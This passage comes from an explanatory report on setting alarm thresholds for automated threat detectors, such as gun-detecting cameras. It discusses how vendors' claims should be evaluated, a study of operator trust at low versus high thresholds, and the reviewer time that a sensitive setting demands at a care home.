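Ndichu and colleagues recommend measuring how much a filter shortens the alert queue at a fixed miss rate, testing it on data collected after its training data, and reporting how its performance declines over time. They also distinguish vendor evidence from peer-reviewed field studies in which analysts used the system. Only a small share of the 87 main studies they reviewed tested a system in real use. *From perception to response*, a review of patient monitoring, adds that anyone reporting the share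 of alerts that were real should give the number of real alerts and the total, and explain how they decided which alerts were real.

A camera buyer can ask for the same information. The most convincing evidence would be a trial on the buyer's own cameras, with the old and new systems running at the same time and someone other than the vendor staging the threats and counting each system's false alarms.

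### Whether to keep a sensitive threshold

There is a strong case for a low threshold where a miss could be catastrophic. Reviewers can dismiss a false alarm in seconds but have no chance to assess a threat that the system does not flag, so even thousands of false alarms for every real alert may be worth accepting. A higher threshold would also consistently miss the same kinds of threat, such as partly hidden guns, however careful the reviewers were.

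Raising the alarm threshold can reduce the total number of missed threats, even though the system detects fewer of them, if operators respond to more of its alarms. *Do We Really Need More Stages?* compared low and high thresholds in a study with students. About 43% of alarms were true with the low threshold and 69% with the high one. These settings imply that the low-threshold system caught about 97% of critical events and the high-threshold system only about 74%. Yet students with the high threshold missed fewer events in total, because they answered practically every alarm, while most of those with the low threshold answered only some.

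However, the students had no picture to check, and the experiment penalized misses and false alarms equally. Critical events were also common, at 30 in every 100. No practical threshold would make 69% of gun alerts real at a typical school, so a site can't expect to earn the same trust by raising its alert threshold.

If operators can't check alarms and a miss is much worse than a false alarm, Manzey and colleagues suggest requiring them to respond to every alarm, as airline pilots must when their collision-avoidance system sounds. This requirement works only if operators have time to respond.

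For the example detector, lowering the threshold so that false alarms rise from one a day to 100 raises the hit rate from 79% to 97%. If operators answered 95% of real alerts before the change, they would have to answer at least 77% afterward for the site to catch more real threats. Checking 100 pictures at 30 seconds each takes 50 minutes a day. A full-time reviewer could manage that, but a carer probably couldn't without neglecting residents, so a care home would need to find somebody else to check the pictures before lowering the threshold.
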